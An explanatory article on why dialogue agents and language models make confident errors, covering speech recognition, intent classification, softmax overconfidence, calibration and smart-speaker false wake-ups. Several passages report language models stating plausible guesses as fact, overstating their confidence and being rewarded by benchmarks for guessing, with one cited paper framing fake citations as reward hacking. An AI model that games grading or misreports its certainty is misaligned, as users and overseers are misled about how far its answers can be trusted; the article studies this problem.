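# Confident errors of dialogue agents on unfamiliar and misleadingly familiar inputs

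## How a spoken assistant works and what its training data covers

A dialogue agent is a computer system that converses with a user in text or speech and may act on the user's behalf, for instance by playing a song or ordering a courier. Chatbots, smart speakers and automated telephone lines all count. Early agents ran on handwritten rules, but current ones learn most of what they do from examples: recordings with transcripts, sentences with labels, conversations, and very large amounts of ordinary text.

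No training set covers everything a person might say. An agent therefore meets inputs unlike anything in its training, as well as inputs that look or sound like a familiar example but call for a different response. Either can produce a wrong answer to which the agent assigns a probability close to certainty, so the user gets no warning. How this happens depends on the agent's parts and what each part learned from, which is easier to see by following a single request. In an example from *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a voice assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street, but noise covers the number and the assistant takes it for fifty.

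### From wake word to spoken reply

A voice assistant starts listening for a command when it detects its wake word, a word or phrase the user says before the request. A small model on the device checks incoming sound for the wake word. *Speech Commands* (2018), which presents a dataset for such models, explains that the check runs on the device because streaming audio from every device to a server all day would be impractical. It adds that the model should seldom trigger on arbitrary talk, since most speech near the device has nothing to do with the assistant. The wake-word detector is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of labels, in this case "wake word" and "no wake word".

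A wake-word detector is trained on short windows of sound. *RepCNN* (2024) describes a very compact detector whose training windows were cut from a million recordings of someone saying the wake word and then a query. A window containing the whole wake word counted as positive. For each positive, 20 random windows were cut that contained only part of the word or none of it, to mimic how rarely the word occurs in running speech. Background noise was added and the volume varied. Random windows contain few phrases that sound almost like the wake word, so some developers collect those on purpose. For the Spanish wake phrase "OK Aura", *Speech Enhancement for Wake-Up-Word detection in Voice Assistants* (2021) describes recordings of volunteers reading "Hola Laura", a sentence about hockey, and a sentence with "aura" as an ordinary noun. An example that shares words or features with a class but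 does not belong to it is called a hard negative.

Once the detector fires, the sound that follows goes to a speech recogniser, the component that turns audio into text (also called automatic speech recognition, or ASR). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of their textbook, describe the common type. It cuts the sound into overlapping slices, one every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns these into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript one letter or word-piece at a time. The probability of a transcript $y_1,\dots,y_n$ given the audio $X$ is

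$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X).$$

Each piece depends on the audio and also on the text already written. That makes this recogniser a generator, a model that produces text piece by piece, each piece conditioned on the input and on what it has already written. It follows that the decoder learns more than the sounds of words. It also learns which words tend to follow which, and where noise blots out a number, that second kind of knowledge can fill the gap. (There is a rival method, connectionist temporal classification, in which the model labels every slice of sound separately and a fixed rule merges the repeats. A recogniser of that type works more like a long row of classifications.)

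A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts. OpenAI trained the second version of its recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of speech, mostly English, with 118,000 hours in 96 other languages. Even a dataset this large doesn't cover all kinds of speech equally well. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a system trained only on adults or on the standard dialect can have trouble transcribing children or speakers of regional dialects.

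The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate, which compares it with a correct one:

$$\text{word error rate}=100\times\frac{\text{substitutions}+\text{insertions}+\text{deletions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}.$$

If a recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" in the seven-word request "send a package to fifteen Oak Street", it makes one substitution, and the word error rate is 14.3%. Transcribing "a package" as "the package" gives the same rate, though that error would do no harm. The measure weights all words equally. According to Jurafsky and Martin, researchers mostly agree that weighting words by importance would be better but have not found a formula that suits every application. The rate can also exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough words that nobody spoke.

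The transcript now reaches the intent classifier. An intent is the action a user wants, chosen from the list the assistant supports. A courier company's assistant might have four: send a package, track a package, book a pickup, and cancel a pickup. Each intent comes with a frame, a form whose blanks (slots) the system must fill before it can act. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the idea to GUS, a travel-planning program of 1977, and describe how present-day systems learn to classify sentences and words from labelled examples. People label each example sentence with the right intent, and each word according to whether it begins a slot value, continues one, or lies outside all of them. In the Oak Street request, "fifteen" begins the house number, "Oak" begins the street name, "Street" continues it, and the other four words lie outside. Companies often add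 handwritten rules, such as a pattern that recognises an alarm request by the words "wake me up", but that pattern also matches "don't wake me up".

The dialogue state is the system's record of the conversation, in particular the slots and values filled so far. If a user asks for a cheap restaurant and adds a turn later that it should be Thai and central, the state holds all three constraints. Here it holds a house number and a street, and if the frame also needs a pickup time, the agent asks for one. The component that maintains the state learns from dialogues labelled at every turn. A wrong value stays in the state until somebody corrects it. Corrections can themselves be misrecognised, because annoyed users speak louder and slower and stretch their syllables, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that recognisers handle such speech worse than ordinary speech.

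Once the slots are filled, ordinary program code places the order. This step has no training examples. The code may check that the house number is a number, and 50 passes that check.

Finally, the assistant composes a reply. Simple systems fill in a template. More elaborate ones use a generator trained on labelled dialogues to turn "recommend" plus a name and a cuisine into an English sentence. A speech synthesiser, also a generator, then produces the sound. *Text-to-Speech* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that modern synthesisers are trained on tens of thousands of hours of speech by thousands of people and can imitate a new voice from perhaps three seconds of speech. A template reply announcing a delivery to fifty Oak Street sounds as confident as one with the right address.

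### Language models and speech models

Many newer agents keep the recogniser and the synthesiser and put a large language model between them. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes this as the design of most practical systems, because developers can swap any one part without touching the others. A language model is a generator. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), selects one, appends it, and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Introduction*, list four stages of training:

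- predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web;
- imitating good responses to instructions;
- learning from pairs of responses, of which a person or another model preferred one;
- practising on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check.

To let the model act, developers give it tools, which are other programs it can call by writing a command. The courier's assistant would write a call to the ordering program with "50 Oak Street" as the address. There is still a fixed list, because the developer decides which tools exist, but the model writes the contents of the call and can also reply to input that fits none of the tools.

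A speech model takes in sound directly, without a transcript. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a survey by Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the waveform into vectors, an adapter converts these to the format in which the language model represents text, and the language model generates text, speech or both. Besides speed, the survey gives two reasons for this approach: a transcript drops the tone of voice, which may be the only sign that a remark is sarcastic, and errors compound in a chain of separate models.

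Developers often train the encoder and the language model separately, on different material, then join them using a smaller amount of paired data. Recorded conversations suitable for this step are scarce, so developers commonly have a synthesiser read text dialogues aloud, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) describes. The resulting speech may lack the restarts, coughs and traffic noise of a real call.

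Companies still offer both designs. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announces GPT-Realtime-2, a speech model that calls tools, and a separate transcriber for developers who want text. Fortin and Schaeff (2026), in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*, present a similar pair from Google.

### Familiar, unfamiliar and misleadingly familiar requests

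A model's training distribution is the range of inputs its training examples come from, together with how often each kind occurs. The frequencies matter as much as the range. *RepCNN*, for example, used 20 negative windows per wake word, a choice that set how common the wake word was in training. An off-distribution input is an input of a kind that was absent or very rare in training.

In the older design of the courier's assistant, which uses an intent classifier, the training set will hold hundreds of ordinary requests like "Send a package to fifteen Oak Street." "What's a good name for a goldfish?" is off-distribution. It is also out of scope, meaning that it matches none of the assistant's supported intents. A request can be out of scope without being off-distribution. If the assistant used a language model, the goldfish question would still be out of scope, but it would hardly be off-distribution,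 because the model's training data probably includes a good deal of text about goldfish.

Suppose the user says "What would it cost to send a package to fifteen Oak Street?" The question contains all seven words of the ordinary request in the same order, but the right response is a price. This is false resemblance, where an input shares surface features with training examples but requires a different response. If the training set held plenty of orders and no price questions, the classifier has learned that these words go with orders, and the user may pay for a delivery they only asked about. The price question is arguably off-distribution too, but a safeguard that looks for strange wording is much less likely to catch it than the goldfish question.

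Sounds can mislead in the same way. For example, "Hola Laura" may trigger a detector for "OK Aura". Radio Rex, a 1920s toy that Jurafsky and Martin mention, was an early case that involved no training data. It was a celluloid dog on a spring, and sound energy at about 500 hertz released the spring. The vowel in "Rex" has its strongest low resonance at roughly that frequency, so the dog seemed to come when called. Presumably it also came when someone said other words with the same vowel.

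Each component has its own training distribution, so an input that is familiar to one component may be unfamiliar to the next. When a six-year-old orders a delivery, the child's voice may be very different from the recordings used to train the speech recogniser, but the sentence, if transcribed correctly, is routine for the intent classifier.

Test inputs that resemble the training data can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Developers estimate accuracy on a test set, a collection of inputs with known answers, and the estimate is sound only if the model did not train on those inputs. Language models train on text from the web, where many public tests are posted, so test questions can end up in the training data and inflate the score. Jurafsky and Martin call this data contamination. Near-copies can have a similar effect. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test requests differ from some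 training sentence only in the house number, and that the other 100 have new wording. A model that gets all of the 900 right and 40 of the 100 scores 94%, but a customer who words a request in a new way has only a 40% chance of being understood correctly. Jurafsky and Martin recommend that developers who will not publish their training data report how much it overlaps with the test data, which at least lets readers see that the score may be inflated.

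### Confidence and calibration

Confidence, in the technical sense, is the probability a model assigns to the output it chooses. An intent classifier computes a raw score for every intent on its list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, even when no intent on the list fits. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence. A generator's confidence in a whole sentence is the product in the equation above.

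Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated model, for every level $p$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence}=p)=p,$$

so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The following invented predictions satisfy this at the one level they cover.

| Request | Predicted intent | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send a package to fifteen Oak Street" | send a package | 80% | right |
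| "Where has my parcel got to?" | track a package | 80% | right |
| "Can someone collect a box on Friday?" | book a pickup | 80% | right |
| "Forget about Friday's collection" | cancel a pickup | 80% | right |
| "What would it cost to send a package to fifteen Oak Street?" | send a package | 80% | wrong |

Four of the five predictions are right, which matches the classifier's 80% confidence, though a real check needs far more predictions at many confidence levels. If the classifier had put 99% on each, with the same outcomes, it would have been overconfident. But calibration depends on the set of predictions. If this classifier were given only price questions like the last one, it could be wrong every time at 80% confidence. A model that is well calibrated on its training distribution may be badly calibrated outside it.

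Agents use confidence to decide when to check with the user. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds on the recogniser's confidence. Below the lowest threshold, the agent says that it did not understand. Between the lowest and the middle, it asks the user to confirm the request. Between the middle and the highest, it only repeats the value in passing. Above the highest, it goes ahead without checking.

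Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are 50%, 80% and 90%, and that the recogniser gives 99% to each of the six correct words and 70% to "fifty". The product is about 66%, so the agent asks whether the address is fifty Oak Street, and the user says no. If "fifty" also gets 99%, the product is about 93% and the agent places the order without checking. Raising the top threshold to 95% would make the agent repeat the house number to the user, but it would also make the agent repeat details from every correct seven-word request that scores 93%.

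## Why trained networks are confident when they are wrong

An agent that checks with the user only when its confidence is low can't catch the errors it makes with high confidence. Such errors are often made, for reasons that differ somewhat between classifiers and generators. A classifier's confidence formula compares its labels only with one another.

### Softmax and the size of the scores

With $K$ labels and raw scores, or logits, $f_1,\dots,f_K$, softmax gives label $k$ the probability

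$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j}}.$$

The denominator is the sum of all $K$ possible numerators, so even for the goldfish question the courier's four intents share the full 100%, and nothing is left over for "none of these". That alone doesn't make the classifier confident, because four equal logits would give 25% each. What matters is the gap between logits. For any two labels $a$ and $b$,

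$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}=f_a-f_b,$$

so the gap is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. A gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, and a gap of 7 means about 1,100 to 1.

A larger input can widen the gaps between logits without adding any evidence. Suppose a network of the common type described below gives three labels the logits (2, 1, 0), and its biases (the constants that each layer adds) are all zero. Multiplying the input by three multiplies every logit by three.

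| Input multiplied by | Logits | Probability of the top label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| 3 | (6, 3, 0) | 0.95 |
| 5 | (10, 5, 0) | 0.99 |

A picture made five times as bright still shows the same object, and the network still ranks the labels in the same order, but its confidence in the top label rises from fairly weak to nearly certain.

### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in almost every direction, whether or not the network has biases. The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within region $l$, the logits are a linear function of the input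 plus a constant, $f(x)=V^l x+a^l$, where each row of the matrix $V^l$ corresponds to one label.

Suppose that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a scaling factor $\alpha>0$ and a label $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(\alpha x)}}\ge 1-\epsilon,$$

and the confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The condition on the rows is mild. Two identical rows would mean that two labels' logits differ by the same constant throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

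The theorem can be proved by following the points $\alpha x$ along a straight line from the origin through $x$ as $\alpha$ grows. Each region is convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, the logit of label $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ is that label's row. This is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and every other logit therefore grows without bound, whatever the constants $a_k$, and softmax gives that label a probability approaching 1. "Almost every" excludes only the inputs for which two labels tie for the largest slope.

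The scaling factor can be small. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and scaled up the pixel values until a trained network assigned some label 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

A radial basis function network does the opposite. It compares an input with each stored training example $x_l$ and scores label $k$ by

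$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2},$$

where the weights $\alpha_{kl}$ come from training and $\gamma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples every term is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each label about $1/K$. With the courier's four intents that would be 25% each. Softmax is the same in both networks, so the blame for the far-away confidence lies with the piecewise linear layers underneath. Hein and colleagues left it as an open problem to get the same guarantee from a class of neural networks.

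Developers commonly correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number, the temperature $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples. With $T=3$, the logits (6, 3, 0) become (2, 1, 0), and the confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.67. But tripling the input raises the original logits to (18, 9, 0), which the same temperature reduces only to (6, 3, 0), so the confidence returns to 0.95. Any fixed temperature only increases how large an input must be before the network becomes nearly certain. Refusing to answer below some confidence also fails, because large enough inputs produce confidence above whatever threshold the developer picks.

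Changing the training helps more, though unevenly. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, searched near each one for the variant that produced the most confident answer, and penalised that confidence. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to $3\times10^{15}$ for the digit network, but stayed at 9.9 for a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories.

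### Where the theorem stops

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, and nobody can type a sentence at three times its size. Text encoders also normalise their internal vectors. A common method, layer normalisation, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so tripling the vector beforehand makes no difference afterwards. (Most current encoders also use attention, which is not piecewise linear, so the proof wouldn't carry over in any case.)

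Limits on size cap a network's confidence but don't necessarily make it low. If an encoder can produce a gap of at most 10 between intent scores, a classifier with four intents can still reach a confidence of $1/(1+3e^{-10})$, or 99.99%. When Hein and colleagues forced their enlarged noise images back into the valid pixel range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them.

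A bigger limitation for dialogue agents is that the theorem covers inputs far from the training data, while many serious failures occur on inputs close to it. The same experiments hint at this, since a digit network that had learned to be as unsure as possible about noise still confidently classified handwritten letters as digits. Before the extra training, the network's mean confidence was 46% on noise and 82% on letters. Afterward, it fell to 10% on noise, the minimum possible with ten labels, but only to 75% on letters.

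### Why confidence still works as a partial warning

In practice, softmax confidence is still useful outside the training data, because it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than chance. The usual measure is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing scores 50%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) notes that plain softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99% on standard image tests, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

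Their explanation starts from the last layer. Leaving out biases, the logit of label $i$ is

$$f_i=\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_i,$$

where $z$ is the vector the network computes from the input, $w_i$ is the weight vector of the label, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. The length of $z$ works like a temperature in reverse, since halving it has the same effect as dividing the logits by two. Training shapes $z$ to pick up whatever distinguishes the training classes. An input without those features tends to produce a shorter vector, or one that points between the labels, and either usually lowers the confidence.

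In one example, a network trained on three kinds of digit produced vectors of length 8 to 10 for digits. For four pictures of clothing, it produced vectors of length 1.3 to 3.9, and its confidence was below 70% on three of them. A network trained on clothing did worse when tested on four digits. It was at least 99.8% confident on two of them, one of which produced a vector as long as those for some pictures of clothing.

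The arrangement of the weight vectors also matters. Normal training spreads them evenly, which leaves a wide zone of low confidence between the classes. When Pearce and colleagues froze the vectors in lopsided or bunched positions and trained the rest of the network, the AUROC fell from about 99% to between 70% and 74%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this drop, because the network still classified more than 99% of the test images correctly.

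To find out why softmax confidence can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on five image datasets and tested each network on the other four datasets. The mean AUROC was 88.4%, which is 11.6 points short of a perfect score. They attributed 4.2 of those points to unfamiliar inputs landing in the network's high-confidence regions and to ambiguous training images. They attributed the other 7.4 to feature overlap, where an unfamiliar input and a familiar one have the same representation in the last layer, so no method that reads only that layer can tell them apart. Networks first trained on a large general image collection showed almost no overlap, which is encouraging for pretrained text encoders too. But the unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets, and Pearce and colleagues caution that softmax confidence may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

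In text, features overlap when inputs share keywords. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word. The words of "Send a package to fifteen Oak Street" give logits of 4 for sending, 1 for tracking, and 0 each for booking and cancelling a pickup, so softmax gives sending 92%. The user then asks, "What would it cost to send a package to fifteen Oak Street?" If "what", "would", "it" and "cost" never appeared in the training sentences and their weights started at zero, those weights are still zero. The price question therefore gets the same logits as the order, and softmax again gives sending 92%.

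A real encoder has been trained on general text in which the word "cost" appears many times, and will represent it somehow. But training on the four intents does little to make the classifier use it. Training pushes up the correct label's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is that label's probability, so at 99% confidence the push is only a hundredth of its maximum. If "send" and "package" already bring every training order to 99%, the classifier's prediction can depend very little on the rest of the sentence. This is also why developers build separate detectors for unsupported requests.

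### Next-word training and memorised answers

A language model also applies softmax, once per token, over its whole vocabulary. It isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, so it can write "I don't know" instead of a wrong one. Whether it does depends on how probable training has made those words.

The first stage of training minimises the average of

$$-\log p(\text{next token}\mid\text{all earlier tokens})$$

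over the training text. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation really follows. The model therefore learns how texts go on, and that coincides with the truth only as far as the texts are true and the question resembles them. A speech recogniser's decoder learns such habits too, and can write fluent sentences over silence.

Most of the tokens in an answer are easy to predict whether or not the answer is right, so a high average token probability can hide a guess. Suppose a model writes a 21-token sentence about someone's birthday, with 99% probability on each of 20 tokens of ordinary grammar and one in twelve on the month. The mean probability per token is about 95%, which looks confident, although the month is a pure guess. The product of all 21 probabilities is only about 7%, mostly because of the guess. But that product is the probability of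 one exact wording, so it also falls when a sentence is long or could be phrased in many ways.

With a memorised answer even the important token can be near certain and wrong. Imagine a riddle that occurs all over the web, always with the same answer, and a user who changes one detail so that a different answer is right. As a simplification, treat the familiar wording and the changed detail as independent pieces of evidence, whose odds multiply. If the familiar wording favours the memorised answer by 1,000 to 1 and the changed detail favours the other answer by 50 to 1, then

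$$\frac{1000}{1}\times\frac{1}{50}=\frac{20}{1},$$

and the memorised answer wins with a probability of $20/21$, or 95%. In log-odds, the familiar wording contributes 6.9 and the changed detail takes away 3.9. The remaining 3.0 is a gap between logits like any other.

In this example the model took the changed detail into account, and this cut the odds of the famous answer fifty-fold. The detail would have had to favour the other answer by more than 1,000 to 1 to reverse the outcome, and by 19,000 to 1 to give the right answer a probability of 95%. The odds of 1,000 to 1 that the model derived from the familiar wording may be accurate. If 1,000 out of 1,001 texts with that wording continue with the famous answer, the model is well calibrated on its training distribution. The changed detail may carry so little weight because people often misquote riddles without changing the answer. No real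 model stores two separate odds and multiplies them, and one that works through a problem step by step may give the detail more weight, so tests on altered riddles are needed to measure how often this error happens.

### The argument that training and grading reward guessing

A model that hasn't memorised an answer could still say that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that two stages of development make this less likely. They focus on hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

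The argument about the first stage is mathematical, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible errors. Build a test that is half valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half errors picked at random. Then use the language model as a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

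$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the "is it valid" (iiv) test that the model misclassifies. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution place on statements above the threshold.

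The factor of two is easiest to see for an error that the classifier wrongly accepts. That error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, more than twice that share. Next-token training tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least about 20%. Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers.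 Neither version proves that hallucination is unavoidable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is not a calibrated model of text.

Later training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the way models are graded discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is never worse than abstaining and almost always better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading. A request for clarification also earns nothing, even though it may be the best reply from a voice agent about to send a courier.

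*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Their remedy is to state the cost of an error in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points and an abstention scores zero, the expected score for answering is

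$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, and at $t=0.9$ it is 9. Kalai and colleagues tried such rules on four leading models of late 2025, which did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but there is weaker evidence for the causal claim that this kind of grading is why deployed models state guesses confidently. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a bad incentive as causes without separating the two by experiment. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) instead attributes overconfidence to training on human preferences, in which raters favor confident-sounding answers and the model learns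 to produce them. The two accounts are compatible, but if raters are the main cause, new benchmark rules will have less effect than Kalai and colleagues hope.

Stating the rule may not be enough, at least for small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of $t=0.75$, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the mean abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by −0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstentions. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt included the probability that the model's answer was correct. This doesn't refute the incentive argument, since nobody had trained these models under such rules. But when Moon trained one of them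 on two thresholds, it failed to follow others consistently.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raises a commercial objection in an essay reported in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. Xing argues that the change could raise costs considerably, and that users would soon leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Someone ordering a courier won't specify one, so the developer has to choose it for them.

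### Whether recent models' confidence holds up on unfamiliar tasks

A threshold set by the developer needs confidence scores that stay reliable when the questions change. If the scores become too high but still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a stricter threshold fixes much of the problem, but no threshold will help if right and wrong answers get the same scores. Here, the AUROC measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

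In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that on difficult medical questions, a model's confidence was barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. They tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and measured its confidence as the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely options. On US medical licensing questions, its accuracy was 72% and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. On specialist questions with ten options, accuracy was 15% and the AUROC was 0.51. The highest AUROC from five methods of correcting the confidence was 0.507.

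Accuracy was so near the 10% expected from blind guessing that many of the right answers were probably lucky, and no signal can predict which guesses will be lucky. The five much larger models that She and colleagues tested next are more informative. These gave their confidence in words, which need not agree with their token probabilities. Qwen3.7-Plus got 57.5% of the specialist questions right, but its AUROC still fell from 0.87 on the licensing questions to 0.61. Kimi-K2.6's AUROC was 0.46 on the licensing questions and 0.49 on the specialist ones, so its stated confidence was not useful on either set.

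In another test, a model's stated chances of success were much too high but still partly distinguished the problems it could solve from those it couldn't. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. Open conjectures have no published solution that a model could have memorised. On the 87 that proved to be clearly stated and still open, its mean stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). Its stated chances separated solved from unsolved problems with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved about one in twenty of the 42 problems it gave a 50% to 59% chance, and three of the 8 it gave 80% to 89%. The selection somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence, because problems whose chances the model overestimated were more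 likely to make the list. Khaitan and colleagues suggest using such numbers to choose which problems to try, and not as literal chances of success.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller in everyday question answering, and it varies by developer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested a less usual task, judging the age of a text's author. It reports that for five of six leading models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, two models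 had better confidence scores than a human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Corrections fitted on one kind of question only partly work on other kinds. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling left a language model overconfident on shifted data. Even its most confident answers were right less often than their probabilities implied. Moon used one trivia set to turn small models' judgements of their own answers into probabilities, then applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set. This worked less well than offering the phrase "I abstain".

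Training models' stated confidence directly looks more promising. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On science and trivia questions outside the training data, their calibration error was lower than with the best method that elicits confidence only once, though their stated confidence still differed from their actual accuracy.

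## Sounds that smart speakers mistake for their wake word

A wake-word detector also compares a confidence score with a threshold, but it can't check with the user when the score is middling, because the device would have to wake up to ask. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) took control of the software on a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. The wake-word model was smaller than 2 megabytes and used about half of the processor's time. It scored each sound between 0 and 1. Above 0.57, the Echo accepted the sound as its wake word, switched on its light and began uploading audio. A score from 0.1 to 0.57 was a "near miss", and no audio left the device. While the Echo was playing music or in a call, the threshold fell to 0.43, presumably because its own sound masks the user's voice and lowers the score of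 a genuine wake word.

Lowering the threshold reduces missed calls but increases false activations. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 genuine calls score between 0.43 and 0.57, and that four phrases in a day of household talk do too. Lowering the threshold from 0.57 to 0.43 would make the speaker answer those 30 calls, but it would also wake by mistake four more times a day. Even a low error rate can produce several false activations a day, because the detector runs continuously. If it made one decision a second and fired wrongly in one second out of 10,000, it would wake about nine times a day. In April 2020 Google began letting users adjust the sensitivity of their speakers, which lets a household choose between the two errors but doesn't make the detector better at telling sounds apart.

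### Thirteen days of television, news and speech

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers from 8 manufacturers in a soundproof chamber. A loudspeaker about a metre away played 24-hour samples of English-language TV series, newscasts and speech recordings, each sample twice, while light sensors detected when a smart speaker's indicator came on. The system then replayed the ten seconds around each activation ten times. Two reviewers discarded every case in which somebody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa". The table lists the remaining accidental triggers from 13 days of material, with example phrases from their project's web page.

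| Speaker | Wake word | Accidental triggers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman Kardon Invoke (Microsoft) | "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 198 | "Montana" |
| Amazon Echo Dot | "Alexa" | 100 | "unacceptable" |
| Amazon Echo Dot | "Computer" | 80 | "Peter" |
| Amazon Echo Dot | "Amazon" | 67 | "and the zone" |
| Amazon Echo Dot | "Echo" | 43 | "tobacco" |
| Google Home Mini | "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | "OK, cool" |
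| Apple HomePod | "Hey Siri" | 9 | "a city" |

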